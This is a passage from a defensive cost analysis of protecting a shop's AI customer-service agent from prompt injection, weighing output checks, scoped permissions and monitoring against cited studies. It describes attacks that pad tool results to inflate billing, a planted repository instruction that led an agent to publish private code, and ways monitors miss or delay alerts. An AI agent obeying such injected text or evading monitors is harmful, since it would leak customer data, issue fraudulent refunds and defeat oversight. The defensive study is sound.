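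Accuracy also did not show how often the reranker withheld information. It removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the discarded memories without seeing the answers, and Bhowmik settled four uncertain cases. Nothing in the memory's content justified the removal in 48 of the 50 cases, and 26 of those 48 memories were relevant to the question. A correct answer became wrong in only three of those 26 cases. The agent usually managed without the missing memory, but the loss might matter more to the shop if V removed the only sentence in a reply that explained how to return a parcel.

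The earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but it ran the reranker and the answers on GPT-4o-mini and compared them with an undefended agent on Gemini. When Bhowmik added an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. Neither that effect nor the remaining 1.5 points was statistically distinguishable from zero.

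A baseline measured under attack can also make a defence look less expensive than it is. He and colleagues measured time and tokens while the agents were under attack. On Gemini 2.5, AttriGuard seemed to add only 7% to the agent's input tokens, because the undefended agent had spent extra tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks. On Llama 3.3, the increase was 99%. The counts also leave out the tokens used by the additional model that AttriGuard calls. A shop with mostly honest customers would badly underestimate its bill if it budgeted for a 7% increase.

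In the same comparison, the IPIGuard defence raised the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 58% to 74%. He et al. found that Gemini often stopped to request the current time, and that IPIGuard reduced these stops by planning the order of tool calls. The shop could perhaps get part of that improvement at almost no cost by including the time in the agent's instructions.

The shop should use the same model version, instructions, tools and test emails in both runs, and change only V. It should also run the undefended agent several times to see how much the results vary when nothing changes. If it plans to upgrade the agent's model, it should measure V either before or after the upgrade, with a fresh baseline either way.

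### Attacks that run up the bill

The estimate so far assumes requests of ordinary length, but an attacker can make them longer. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control the results returned by an outside service that an agent already uses. The attacker returns a plausible but padded result, with a prompt to fetch the next page. The agent keeps each result in its history and sends the whole history to the model at every later step, so the operator pays for the same padding each time.

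If the first prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, N model calls process N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 input tokens. With P and T both at 1,000, three calls use 6,000 tokens and thirty calls use 465,000, more than 77 times as many. A judge that receives the full history at every step would add a cost that grows in the same way.

Among the 69 attack sessions that the researchers could price, the most expensive cost $3.40, and 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive of nine sessions without an attack cost $0.025. The researchers propose four limits, which the application checks before each new model call: the size of the prompt, its growth from one step to the next, the number of repeated calls, and the total spent in the session. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replays. Few developers seem to use such limits. Of 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for connecting agents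 to tools, 17 had at least one of the four, and only one limited spending.

Deleting old results would also limit the cost, but the agent may need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases after deletion, and in 10 or 11 of 12 when the software replaced old results with short summaries of the facts. On tasks that did not need the old text, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising it.

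To budget for these attacks, the shop can multiply the number of hostile sessions it fears by the maximum cost of each. Ten thousand sessions at $3.40 would cost $34,000, nearly six times V's normal token charge. A limit of $0.10 per session would reduce this to roughly $1,000, plus any overshoot from the last call in each session. The limit is four times the cost of the most expensive honest session in the tests, but nine sessions is a small sample. The shop should check the limit against its own longest cases to avoid false alarms.

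Staff time needs a limit as well. If V passed every blocked email to a person, 10,000 hostile emails would cost $40,000 in staff time, at $4 each, even if the model calls cost almost nothing. Replying automatically to senders whom V has blocked repeatedly would avoid most of that. The shop doesn't know how many such attacks to expect, so it budgets for them in a reserve separate from V's ordinary annual cost.

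### The annual cost of V

The shop assumes that V wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests, or 5,000 a year. At $4 each, equivalent to five minutes of staff time at $48 an hour, these errors cost $20,000 a year.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Build cost, spread over two years | $15,000 |
| Upkeep | $6,000 |
| Model calls | $6,000 |
| Wrongly blocked requests | $20,000 |
| Delay | $0 |
| Total | $47,000 |

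The weakest figure is the 0.5% rate of wrongly blocked requests, which is well below the 2% to 5% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured for AgentSentry. V may do better than AgentSentry because many of its checks are simple rules on a narrow set of tasks. At 2%, wrongly blocked requests would cost $80,000 a year, bringing V's total cost to $107,000. The $4 cost per wrongly blocked request may also be too low, since it doesn't include customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

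Testing can narrow the range before the shop commits itself. If V checked about 600 honest emails without a false alarm, the shop could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. The trial period in which V only logs its verdicts can provide a larger sample at little extra cost. If staff found 50 false alarms among 10,000 emails, the rate would likely be between 0.36% and 0.64%, at a cost of about $14,500 to $25,500 a year.

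If fixed rules could settle four out of five emails and the shop sent only the rest to the judge, the token charge would fall from $6,000 to $1,200. Replacing the $2 judge with one that costs $4 per million tokens would add $6,000 if every email still went to it. The better judge would pay for itself if it prevented 1,500 false alarms a year by lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.35%.

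## Estimating what narrower permissions cost

When ordinary code enforces permission scoping (P), it adds almost nothing to the token bill. Besides the $17,500 a year for build and upkeep, P costs the shop staff time and unfinished work:

approvals and lost function = (approvals × minutes per approval × staff cost per minute) + (abandoned tasks × cost of each)

Both counts depend on what the shop lets the agent do without asking.

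### What a permission covers

A permission can limit which tools an agent may call, what arguments it may pass, which records it may reach and how long access lasts. For example, the shop could let its agent use the refund tool for amounts up to a cap, only for the order under discussion and only until the case closes.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools in one repository to summarise that repository's open issues. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token that only allowed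 reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the user's next job, repairing a failed build. Parkinson et al. propose temporary permissions that expire sooner the more powerful they are, for instance after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. They have not yet tested the idea.

A limit on each call still lets an attacker make many small calls. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on single calls and on totals, using GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Limits on single calls, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum amount, cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals cut it to 9.1% without further loss of benign utility. The shop should therefore cap the total refunded on an order as well as each refund.

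### Fixed roles and permissions for each task

Surapani and colleagues define role-based access control as assigning permissions to a role, such as "support agent". Attribute-based control also bases permissions on the person, the record, the action and the circumstances. P combines the two. The agent's role includes the refund tool, but code checks the order and the amount at every call.

A fixed role is simple to define, but it has to cover every task the agent might receive. The alternative is to work out the permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the two on 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. Noyan trained a small language model, with 355 million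 parameters, on 500 of the tasks to predict these permissions from the task's description, then tested it on the other 100.

Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 by risk and measured how much of the total weight each method removed. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9%, and adding the trained model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of the test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they did not need, compared with 23% for the trained model. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

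The 84.4% figure also counts removing a necessary permission as a gain, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Since the tasks included no attacks, the figure measures how much less an attacker could reach but doesn't measure the reduction in the company's losses.

Writing rules by hand requires knowing how each department works. Noyan wrote three rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions where company policy allowed the pair. Without the exceptions, the rules took effect on seven test tasks and removed a necessary permission from six. With the exceptions, the rules changed nothing while the trained model was working. If an attacker bypassed the model, the rules would reduce the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but would also block 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' tasks. Of the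 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking for the pair when the permissions are used should avoid nearly all of these refusals, though Noyan did not test this.

Rules also need upkeep. Sandboxes isolate an agent's tools from the rest of a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A language model can do part of this work but makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a model labelled 120 tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting data. Simulated bans on each kind of action, based on those labels, missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The shop has only three tools, so a developer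 can label them by hand.

For the shop, fixed rules tied to the order record are a better choice than predicted permissions. If 23% of its requests failed because the prediction left out a needed permission, and each failure cost $5, the total would be $1.15 million a year. The prediction would also depend on the text of the request, which a stranger writes.

### Approvals and fading attention

A team can send a person the decisions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to grant an unusually large refund. Reviewing them takes that person's time, and approvals become less useful if people stop reading what they approve.

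In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. An experiment in the August article provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviewed each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

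The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the shop's staff may well be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% suggests that a long run of approvals makes people less attentive.

Other evidence comes from people who avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*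 (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on trust, time and fatigue.

Asking people to write their own rules may not help. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions.

| How participants gave permission | Prompts | Total time | Share of prompted excess actions they approved |
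|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| Approved what a model passed on to them | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| Wrote four rules first | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 67% |

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Writing the rules also used up much of the time they saved on prompts. The comparison is weakened because Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, and because an excess action could be helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. People who were asked to approve each action also refused about 6% of those the task required. If the shop's staff wrongly refused 6% of 10,000 honest refunds, at $5 per wrong refusal, that would cost another $3,000 a year.

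The participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each one. At that speed, the shop's 10,000 approvals would cost about $1,000 a year instead of the $15,000 it assumes. But nobody can open an order record and compare it with an email in eight seconds, so a falling approval bill may mean that staff have stopped checking. The shop can find out by timing approvals and occasionally inserting a fake refund request that staff should refuse.

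People may consider each decision more carefully if they have fewer to make and the choices are clearer. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, though this may be because plans give people more to disagree with. For the shop, a useful prompt would show the order, the amount paid, earlier refunds and the customer's message on one screen.

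### Permissions that code enforces

Several research defences try to avoid approvals by having code check each of the agent's actions against limits drawn from the user's request. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared five of them, including their own. In the first four, the agent's own model writes the limits:

- Progent has the model write a policy on which tools and arguments it may use, and update the policy after each call.
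- IPIGuard has it plan a graph of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
- DRIFT has it plan a sequence of calls with a checklist of permitted arguments, and then checks any departures from the plan.
- CaMeL has it write a program, which runs in an interpreter that tracks where every value came from.
- CapLite derives its policy from the tools' descriptions by fixed rules. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads outside data, and code rejects the action unless the user's request states the recipient, amount or object involved.

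Xu and colleagues tested them on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen were small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. Each model attempted 97 AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The attack success rate covers the 929 combinations in which the attacker needed a tool call, or 13,935 runs across the 15 models.

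| Defence | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Tokens per run | Utility per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 2,322 | 28,000 | 1.79 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 676 | 63,400 | 0.64 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 435 | 60,500 | 0.59 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 214 | 28,100 | 1.24 |
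| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 20 | 93,700 | 0.29 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 0 | 17,100 | 1.69 |

The defences that stopped the most attacks also caused the most ordinary tasks to fail. Small models are bad at writing their own limits. Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes agents attempted under attack, depending on the model, yet attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL was far more secure, but on one model, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of runs produced no runnable program. Repeated attempts to repair faulty programs also help explain the number of tokens it used.

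Some of the zero attack success rates came from agents that did almost nothing. DRIFT allowed no successful attacks on four models, but those agents completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of the attacked tasks. CaMeL's zero on Granite-4.2-8B has the same explanation. Even CapLite's agents made a change in only 24.4% of attacked runs, which left attackers fewer chances. CapLite's checks did stop some attacks, however. When the researchers removed the component that compares each action with the user's request, 106 of 7,432 attacks on eight of the models succeeded.

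CapLite would turn some refused tasks into requests for approval. For example, if a customer wrote "please refund my last order", CapLite would ask for confirmation because the order number would appear only in the shop's database. Nobody answered these requests in the test, so the runs counted as failures and made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks. In most of the other failures, the model either planned the wrong changes or failed the task even though no check stopped it.

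The shop could not adopt CapLite unchanged, because the design treats whoever writes the request as trusted. If a thief emailed the shop with someone else's order number, the refund would pass that check because the email states the order. P has to confirm from the shop's own records that the order belongs to the sender.

### Results on stronger models

Du and colleagues tested three of these defences on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, along with their own system, RATION, which extracts limits from the user's request and adds others from records of similar tasks. The tests used AgentDojo and DTap, a newer test set that covers 14 fields of work. One field is customer service, which includes refunds, returns and cancellations. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then benign utility.

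| Defence | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | DTap, GPT-5.4 | DTap customer service, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5%, 86.0% | 38.7%, 80.7% | 40.6%, 94.4% |
| Progent | 7.1%, 80.9% | 31.1%, 77.1% | 32.7%, 90.0% |
| DRIFT | 9.2%, 73.1% | 29.2%, 67.5% | 13.9%, 89.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.2%, 42.5% | 28.4%, 68.7% | 33.7%, 93.8% |
| RATION | 0.0%, 83.6% | 16.5%, 80.4% | 4.0%, 92.5% |

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced GPT-4.1's benign utility by about 5 points, compared with almost 16 points for the mostly small models. CaMeL still lowered GPT-4.1's by more than 43 points. On DTap, CaMeL kept more function but stopped far fewer attacks, perhaps partly because the researchers used a version that only approximates CaMeL's data tracking. As in the CapLite study, the researchers' own defence had the best overall results.

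The measured benefit of a defence depends on the baseline as well as on the defence. Without any defence, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 0.2% on AgentDojo, so no defence could have lowered it much, but the same model's rate on DTap was 38.7%. A company that used only the AgentDojo result would conclude that GPT-5.4 needs no further protection.

### Utility per token

The last column of the CapLite table divides the percentage of tasks completed under attack by the number of tokens per run, in thousands. The undefended agent scores highest, at 1.79, because this ratio leaves out much of the benefit of security. A successful attack lowers the score only if it also stops the agent from finishing the user's task, so an agent that answers a customer correctly but also sends money to a thief is not penalised.

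Du and colleagues subtract the attack success rate from the tasks completed before dividing by tokens. Applied to the CapLite results, their formula gives CapLite the highest score, 1.70, followed by 1.20 for the undefended agent and 1.19 for DRIFT. But subtraction gives one successful attack the same weight as one failed task, even though a failed task costs the shop $5 and a fraudulent refund could cost it hundreds of dollars.

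Token use is also a poor measure of what these defences cost. CapLite used 10,900 fewer tokens per run than the undefended agent, which would save the shop about $22,000 a year at $2 per million. But if benign utility fell by 31 points, as it did in the test, the abandoned tasks would cost nearly $1.6 million.

### The annual cost of P

P limits refunds to the order under discussion and caps the amount. The shop assumes that 1% of requests, or 10,000 a year, need a person's approval. At two minutes each and $45 an hour, the approvals cost $15,000 a year. The shop also assumes that 1,000 tasks a year are abandoned because of P, at a cost of $5 each.

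| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Build cost, spread over two years | $12,500 |
| Upkeep | $5,000 |
| Approvals | $15,000 |
| Abandoned tasks | $5,000 |
| Total | $37,500 |

The number of abandoned tasks, 0.1% of requests, is the least certain figure. The defences in the customer-service test lowered benign utility by 0.6 to 5 points, though these differences are imprecise because each result has a margin of about 4 to 5 points. P may do better because it restricts one tool and checks it against a reliable record. But a loss of 0.6 points would cost $30,000 a year instead of $5,000 and raise P's total to $62,500. To be 95% confident that P causes fewer than one honest request in a thousand to fail, the shop would need to test about 3,000 honest requests and find no failures caused by P.

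The number of approvals depends mainly on the cap. If raising it from $50 to $100 halved the approvals, staff would check about 20 refunds each working day instead of 40, and the shop would save $7,500 a year. But a thief could take twice as much per refund without approval, so the higher cap is worthwhile only if it adds less than $7,500 a year to the expected loss.

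## Estimating what monitoring costs

Output validation (V) and permission scoping (P) intervene before the agent acts. Monitoring (M) mostly works from a record of what the agent has already done, and its largest running cost is the time people spend reading alerts. On top of the $28,000 a year for build and upkeep, the shop has to budget for:

monitoring charges = storage + (requests scored × tokens per request × price per token) + (alerts × minutes per alert × staff cost per minute) + incident response

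### Logs and privacy

To investigate an alert, staff need the customer's email, the data the agent retrieved, its tool calls and its reply. If that comes to 5,000 tokens per request, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text, a year's records fill about 20 gigabytes. The disk space costs very little. Most of the $3,000 the shop assumes for storage pays for a service that makes the records searchable, backs them up and restricts who can open them.

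The records contain names, addresses and purchases, so the shop should tell customers that it keeps them, limit which employees can read them and delete them after a set period. Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, customers can also ask for a copy of their data. If 100 customers a year did so, and each request took half an hour at $60 an hour, the work would cost $3,000. The shop leaves this cost out of its estimate because it already keeps customers' emails and has to answer such requests. A business that stored no conversations before it added monitoring should include the cost.

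The log is also a new target, since a thief who copied it would get every customer's correspondence. Deleting records after 30 days limits that exposure, but staff may then be unable to trace an attack discovered later. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". At the shop, every false alarm leads an employee to read an honest customer's messages.

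### Scoring the requests

In automated scoring, a model or a set of rules gives each request a suspicion score, and the monitor raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, estimates the token cost from the average length of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from real traffic. The shop can make the same estimate from a random sample of its own emails.

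At 5,000 tokens per request, scoring everything with a model that charges $2 per million input tokens would cost $10,000 a year. The shop's $2,000 budget is enough if a small model at $0.10 per million reads every record, for $500, and passes the most suspicious 15% to the $2 model, for $1,500. These figures assume that both models return only a score and read each record once. A monitor that rereads the growing record after each of three equal steps uses twice as many tokens.

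According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's monitoring of its own most capable models adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The undefended agent that Wang and colleagues tested would cost about $13,700 per million requests at gpt-6-sol prices. As a rough check, monitoring at the same rate would add about $2,700.

A cheap first filter saves a lot, but it can become the main expense. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that read every exchange and passed about 10% to a model three times as expensive. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the total cost because it ran on everything. The researchers then replaced it with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces while it writes. In a month of real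 traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, using about an eighth of the computing that the earlier pair needed. These filters block answers, but a monitor that only raises alerts can save money in the same way.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The shop rents its model and cannot see the internal activations that a probe needs, so its first filter has to be fixed rules or a small model.

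An attack that the first filter marks as safe never reaches the better model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains that escalating more cases raises the cost and reduces the number of missed attacks. The settings need testing on each kind of text, because a badly matched threshold sent most cases to the slowest stage on one of the paper's datasets.

### Why most alerts are false

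Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000,000 requests a year are attacks. M detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of honest requests. Staff then receive 80 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so under 4% of the alerts are true. Most alerts are false despite the low false-alarm rate because honest requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one.

Overlooking this ratio is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If monitoring software detects every intrusion but also flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only 2% of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 100,000, about two-thirds are real, and the share is still 58% when the software detects only 70% of intrusions. *Base-Rate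 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) concludes that the problem remains and that people still misjudge how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

Reducing false alarms would also help the shop more than improving detection. Perfect detection would raise the share of its alerts that are real only from 3.8% to 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the current share and save $10,000 a year. The costs in the table are based on ten minutes per alert at $60 an hour and include only the time spent on false alerts.

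| False-alarm rate | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real | Cost of reviewing false alerts | Annual cost of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2.0% | $40,000 | $73,000 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 3.8% | $20,000 | $53,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4% | $10,000 | $43,000 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 13.8% | $5,000 | $38,000 |
| 0.008% | 80 | 50% | $800 | $33,800 |

Each day of development costs the shop $700 a year, so halving the rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would justify up to 14 extra days.

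Published rates vary too widely to show what rate the shop should expect. Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of real traffic in an early version and 0.05% in the later one. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its employees' coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months among tens of millions of sessions, and that many of those came from deliberate tests. That is below 0.01%, but employees' coding sessions are probably easier to judge than emails from strangers. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. At the shop, a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alerts and cost $1 million.

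The shop also has to check whether a published false-alarm rate is per request or per step the agent takes. If the rate is 0.2% per step and a request takes three steps, nearly 0.6% of honest requests will raise an alert.

People who review alerts also get worn down when few of the alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to rules designed to miss nothing and to limited staff time. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. The shop's reviewer would see about eight alerts per working day and a real one every three days. If boredom led the reviewer to dismiss a quarter of the real alerts, M would cost the same but catch 60 attacks instead of 80.

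### Thresholds and samples

Lowering the alert threshold catches more attacks, but each additional detection may cost far more than the average. At the shop's current setting, reviewing false alerts costs $250 per attack detected. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.6%, the shop would detect ten more attacks but review 4,000 more false alerts, at a cost of $4,000 per additional attack detected.

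Staff don't have to treat every alert alike. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, which lie between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes detection useless. For example, the shop could review a low-scoring alert only if the same sender triggers another. An attacker could evade this rule by using a new address each time.

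Scoring a random 10% of requests would cut the cost of scoring and review from $22,000 to $2,200, but it would also cut the number of attacks detected from 80 to eight. This saves $275 for each attack no longer detected, so the shop would lose money overall if a timely alert usually saves more than that. Choosing which requests to score by risk makes more sense. If a quarter of requests lead to a refund or disclose customer data, the shop could score only those and avoid most of the false alerts while still covering the actions that lose money.

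Random checks are also a poor way to find attacks that M misses. About 20 of the 998,000 requests without an alert would be missed attacks, so a sample of 1,000 would have a 2% chance of including one. Sending test attacks is a cheaper way to measure how well M detects attacks.

### A cost model from security operations

A security operations centre is a team that investigates alerts from an organisation's computer systems. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models whether such a team would save money by giving its analysts a language model. The modelled centre receives 1,000 alerts a day. Automatic filters leave 208 real incidents for the analysts, who spend 10, 30 or 60 minutes on each, depending on its severity. An hour of work costs from $59 for a junior analyst to $101 for a senior one, including benefits. These inputs imply about 69 hours of work and $4,800 in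 staff costs a day. The pay figures come from US government statistics, but the times and the mix of severities rest on the researchers' experience and a review by practitioners.

With a language model, a task takes 75% of its former time, which includes writing the prompt and checking the output. If the answer is wrong, the analyst loses that time and then does the whole task by hand. For a model with accuracy E, the average time as a share of the original is therefore:

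E × 0.75 + (1 − E) × 1.75 = 1.75 − E

A model that is right 92% of the time saves analysts 17% of their time. At 75% accuracy it saves no time, and at 58% the work takes 17% longer.

Because most inputs are uncertain, Casoria and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 random draws for each configuration. They compared six types of model, three rented by the token and three on dedicated hardware, under different levels of uncertainty and one-off cost. Most configurations were unprofitable. Only the more accurate rented models had at least an 80% chance of being profitable, and only when one-off costs, spread over three years, were below 10% of the existing staff bill and inputs varied by only about 5%. When inputs varied by 25%, no model had an 80% chance of being profitable.

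Profits were much larger when no human checked the model's work, but the calculation then has to allow for errors that nobody notices. With the most accurate rented model, more than one breach every seven years, at the US average cost of $10.22 million, would cancel the gain.

Staff time can be treated the same way in M. The shop's ten minutes and $60 an hour are close to the model's figures for a minor alert and a junior analyst, and in both cases staff time costs far more than tokens. The shop can also use the formula to decide whether to have a language model help its reviewer. At 92% accuracy, this would save 17% of $20,000, or $3,400 a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it took fewer than five days to build.

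The alert figures do not apply to the shop, because the centre's filters remove false alarms before the analysts see them, while false alarms are nearly all of the shop reviewer's work. If Casoria and colleagues' analysts spent ten minutes on each of the 792 filtered-out alerts, they would need another 132 hours a day. The simulation also leaves out containing an attack and recovering from it, and assumes that analysts notice every wrong answer. That last assumption would be dangerous for M, because closing a real alert by mistake means a loss that the shop has paid to avoid. The finding that most configurations lose money does not apply to monitoring itself, since the study compares two ways of handling alerts that the centre already receives.

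### When an alert comes too late

An alert saves money only if a person or program acts on it before the loss. Pramod and colleagues measured whether alerts came in time using a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. In prompt injection attacks, the median window was two messages long. The monitor that most often flagged attacks in time read the whole history and judged the agent's latest action. It flagged 99.7% of successful injections, but at most 94.9% within the window. A monitor that saw only the current message flagged 81.5%, and 62.4% within the window.

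A third monitor, which judged the content of the conversation instead of the agent's action, did little better than chance. The harmless cases in this test contained the same injected text, but the agent had ignored it. The shop should therefore decide whether it wants alerts for every attempted attack or only for successful ones, since with the first, staff will also have to review attacks that have already failed.

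A monitor can flag most harmful runs but raise its alerts at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 fixed rules on records of coding agents. The rules flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent did something harmful, but more than three-quarters of those alerts came before it had done anything wrong. Only 23% came within three steps after the first violation, compared with 24% for alerts at random times. Staff who investigated these alerts as they arrived would usually have found nothing wrong and might have let the agent continue. A test that counts every escalation to a person as a catch therefore overstates what monitoring prevents.

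OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stops a training or evaluation run if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. These response times are short enough for a job that runs for days, but the shop's agent can issue a refund in seconds. If the reviewer reads alerts once each weekday morning, an alert waits 22 hours on average and up to three days over a weekend. Round-the-clock monitoring at $60 an hour would cost about $526,000 a year.

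A cheaper option is to have software hold any refund that M flags until the reviewer sees it. M then works partly like the approvals under P, and some of the 2,000 honest customers whose requests it flags will wait longer for their money. The hold doesn't help once the agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger. In that case, M can only help the shop warn the customer and stop the next attempt.

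### The annual cost of M

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Build cost, spread over two years | $20,000 |
| Upkeep | $8,000 |
| Scoring | $2,000 |
| Storage | $3,000 |
| Review of 2,000 false alerts | $20,000 |
| Total | $53,000 |

The total leaves out the 80 real alerts. Reading them would cost $800, and if each led to two hours of work to reverse a refund, block a sender or write to a customer, that work would cost another $9,600. The shop would have to do some of it even without M, after the victims complained, so only the extra work is a cost of monitoring. The shop covers that cost from the reserve it keeps for attacks that run up its bill.

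The cost depends as much on the time per alert as on the number of alerts. If each alert took 20 minutes to review instead of ten, M would cost $73,000. The shop can measure both before it commits to paying for a reviewer's hours, by having M score old emails. It should expect about 200 false alerts among 100,000 past requests, and timing staff as they review them would cost around $2,000.

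## Estimating how much a defence reduces expected losses

Output validation (V), permission scoping (P) and monitoring (M) would cost the shop $47,000, $37,500 and $53,000 a year. To find out what it would get for the money, the shop has to estimate its expected annual loss with and without each defence. It assumes that, with no defence in place, 100 of its 1,000,000 requests a year are attacks, that 20% of the attacks succeed, and that a success costs $10,000 on average:

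100 × 20% × $10,000 = $200,000 a year

An error in any factor carries straight through to the result. If the true number of attacks is 200, the expected loss is $400,000.

### Attempts per year

Public incident records, such as those behind OWASP's list, show what kinds of attack happen, but they aren't enough to estimate how often an application is attacked. That estimate also requires the number of applications exposed and the share of incidents that victims reported.

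The shop's own emails are better evidence. If it has M score 100,000 past requests, as it planned to do to measure false alarms, the sample would contain about ten attacks at a rate of 100 per million requests. M would find about eight of them at its 80% detection rate. A count of eight is compatible with anything from 43 to 197 attacks a year, and staff would have to separate the eight real attacks from about 200 false alerts. Old emails also can't show what happens after a successful thief tells others about the trick.

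The team has to count attempts in the same unit it uses for the success rate. The shop counts each hostile email as one attempt. If ten thieves each send ten emails, that makes 100 attempts, and at a 20% success rate per email the shop should expect 20 successes. If the attempts are independent, each thief has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A team that multiplied the 100 emails by 89% would expect 89 successes and overstate its loss more than fourfold.

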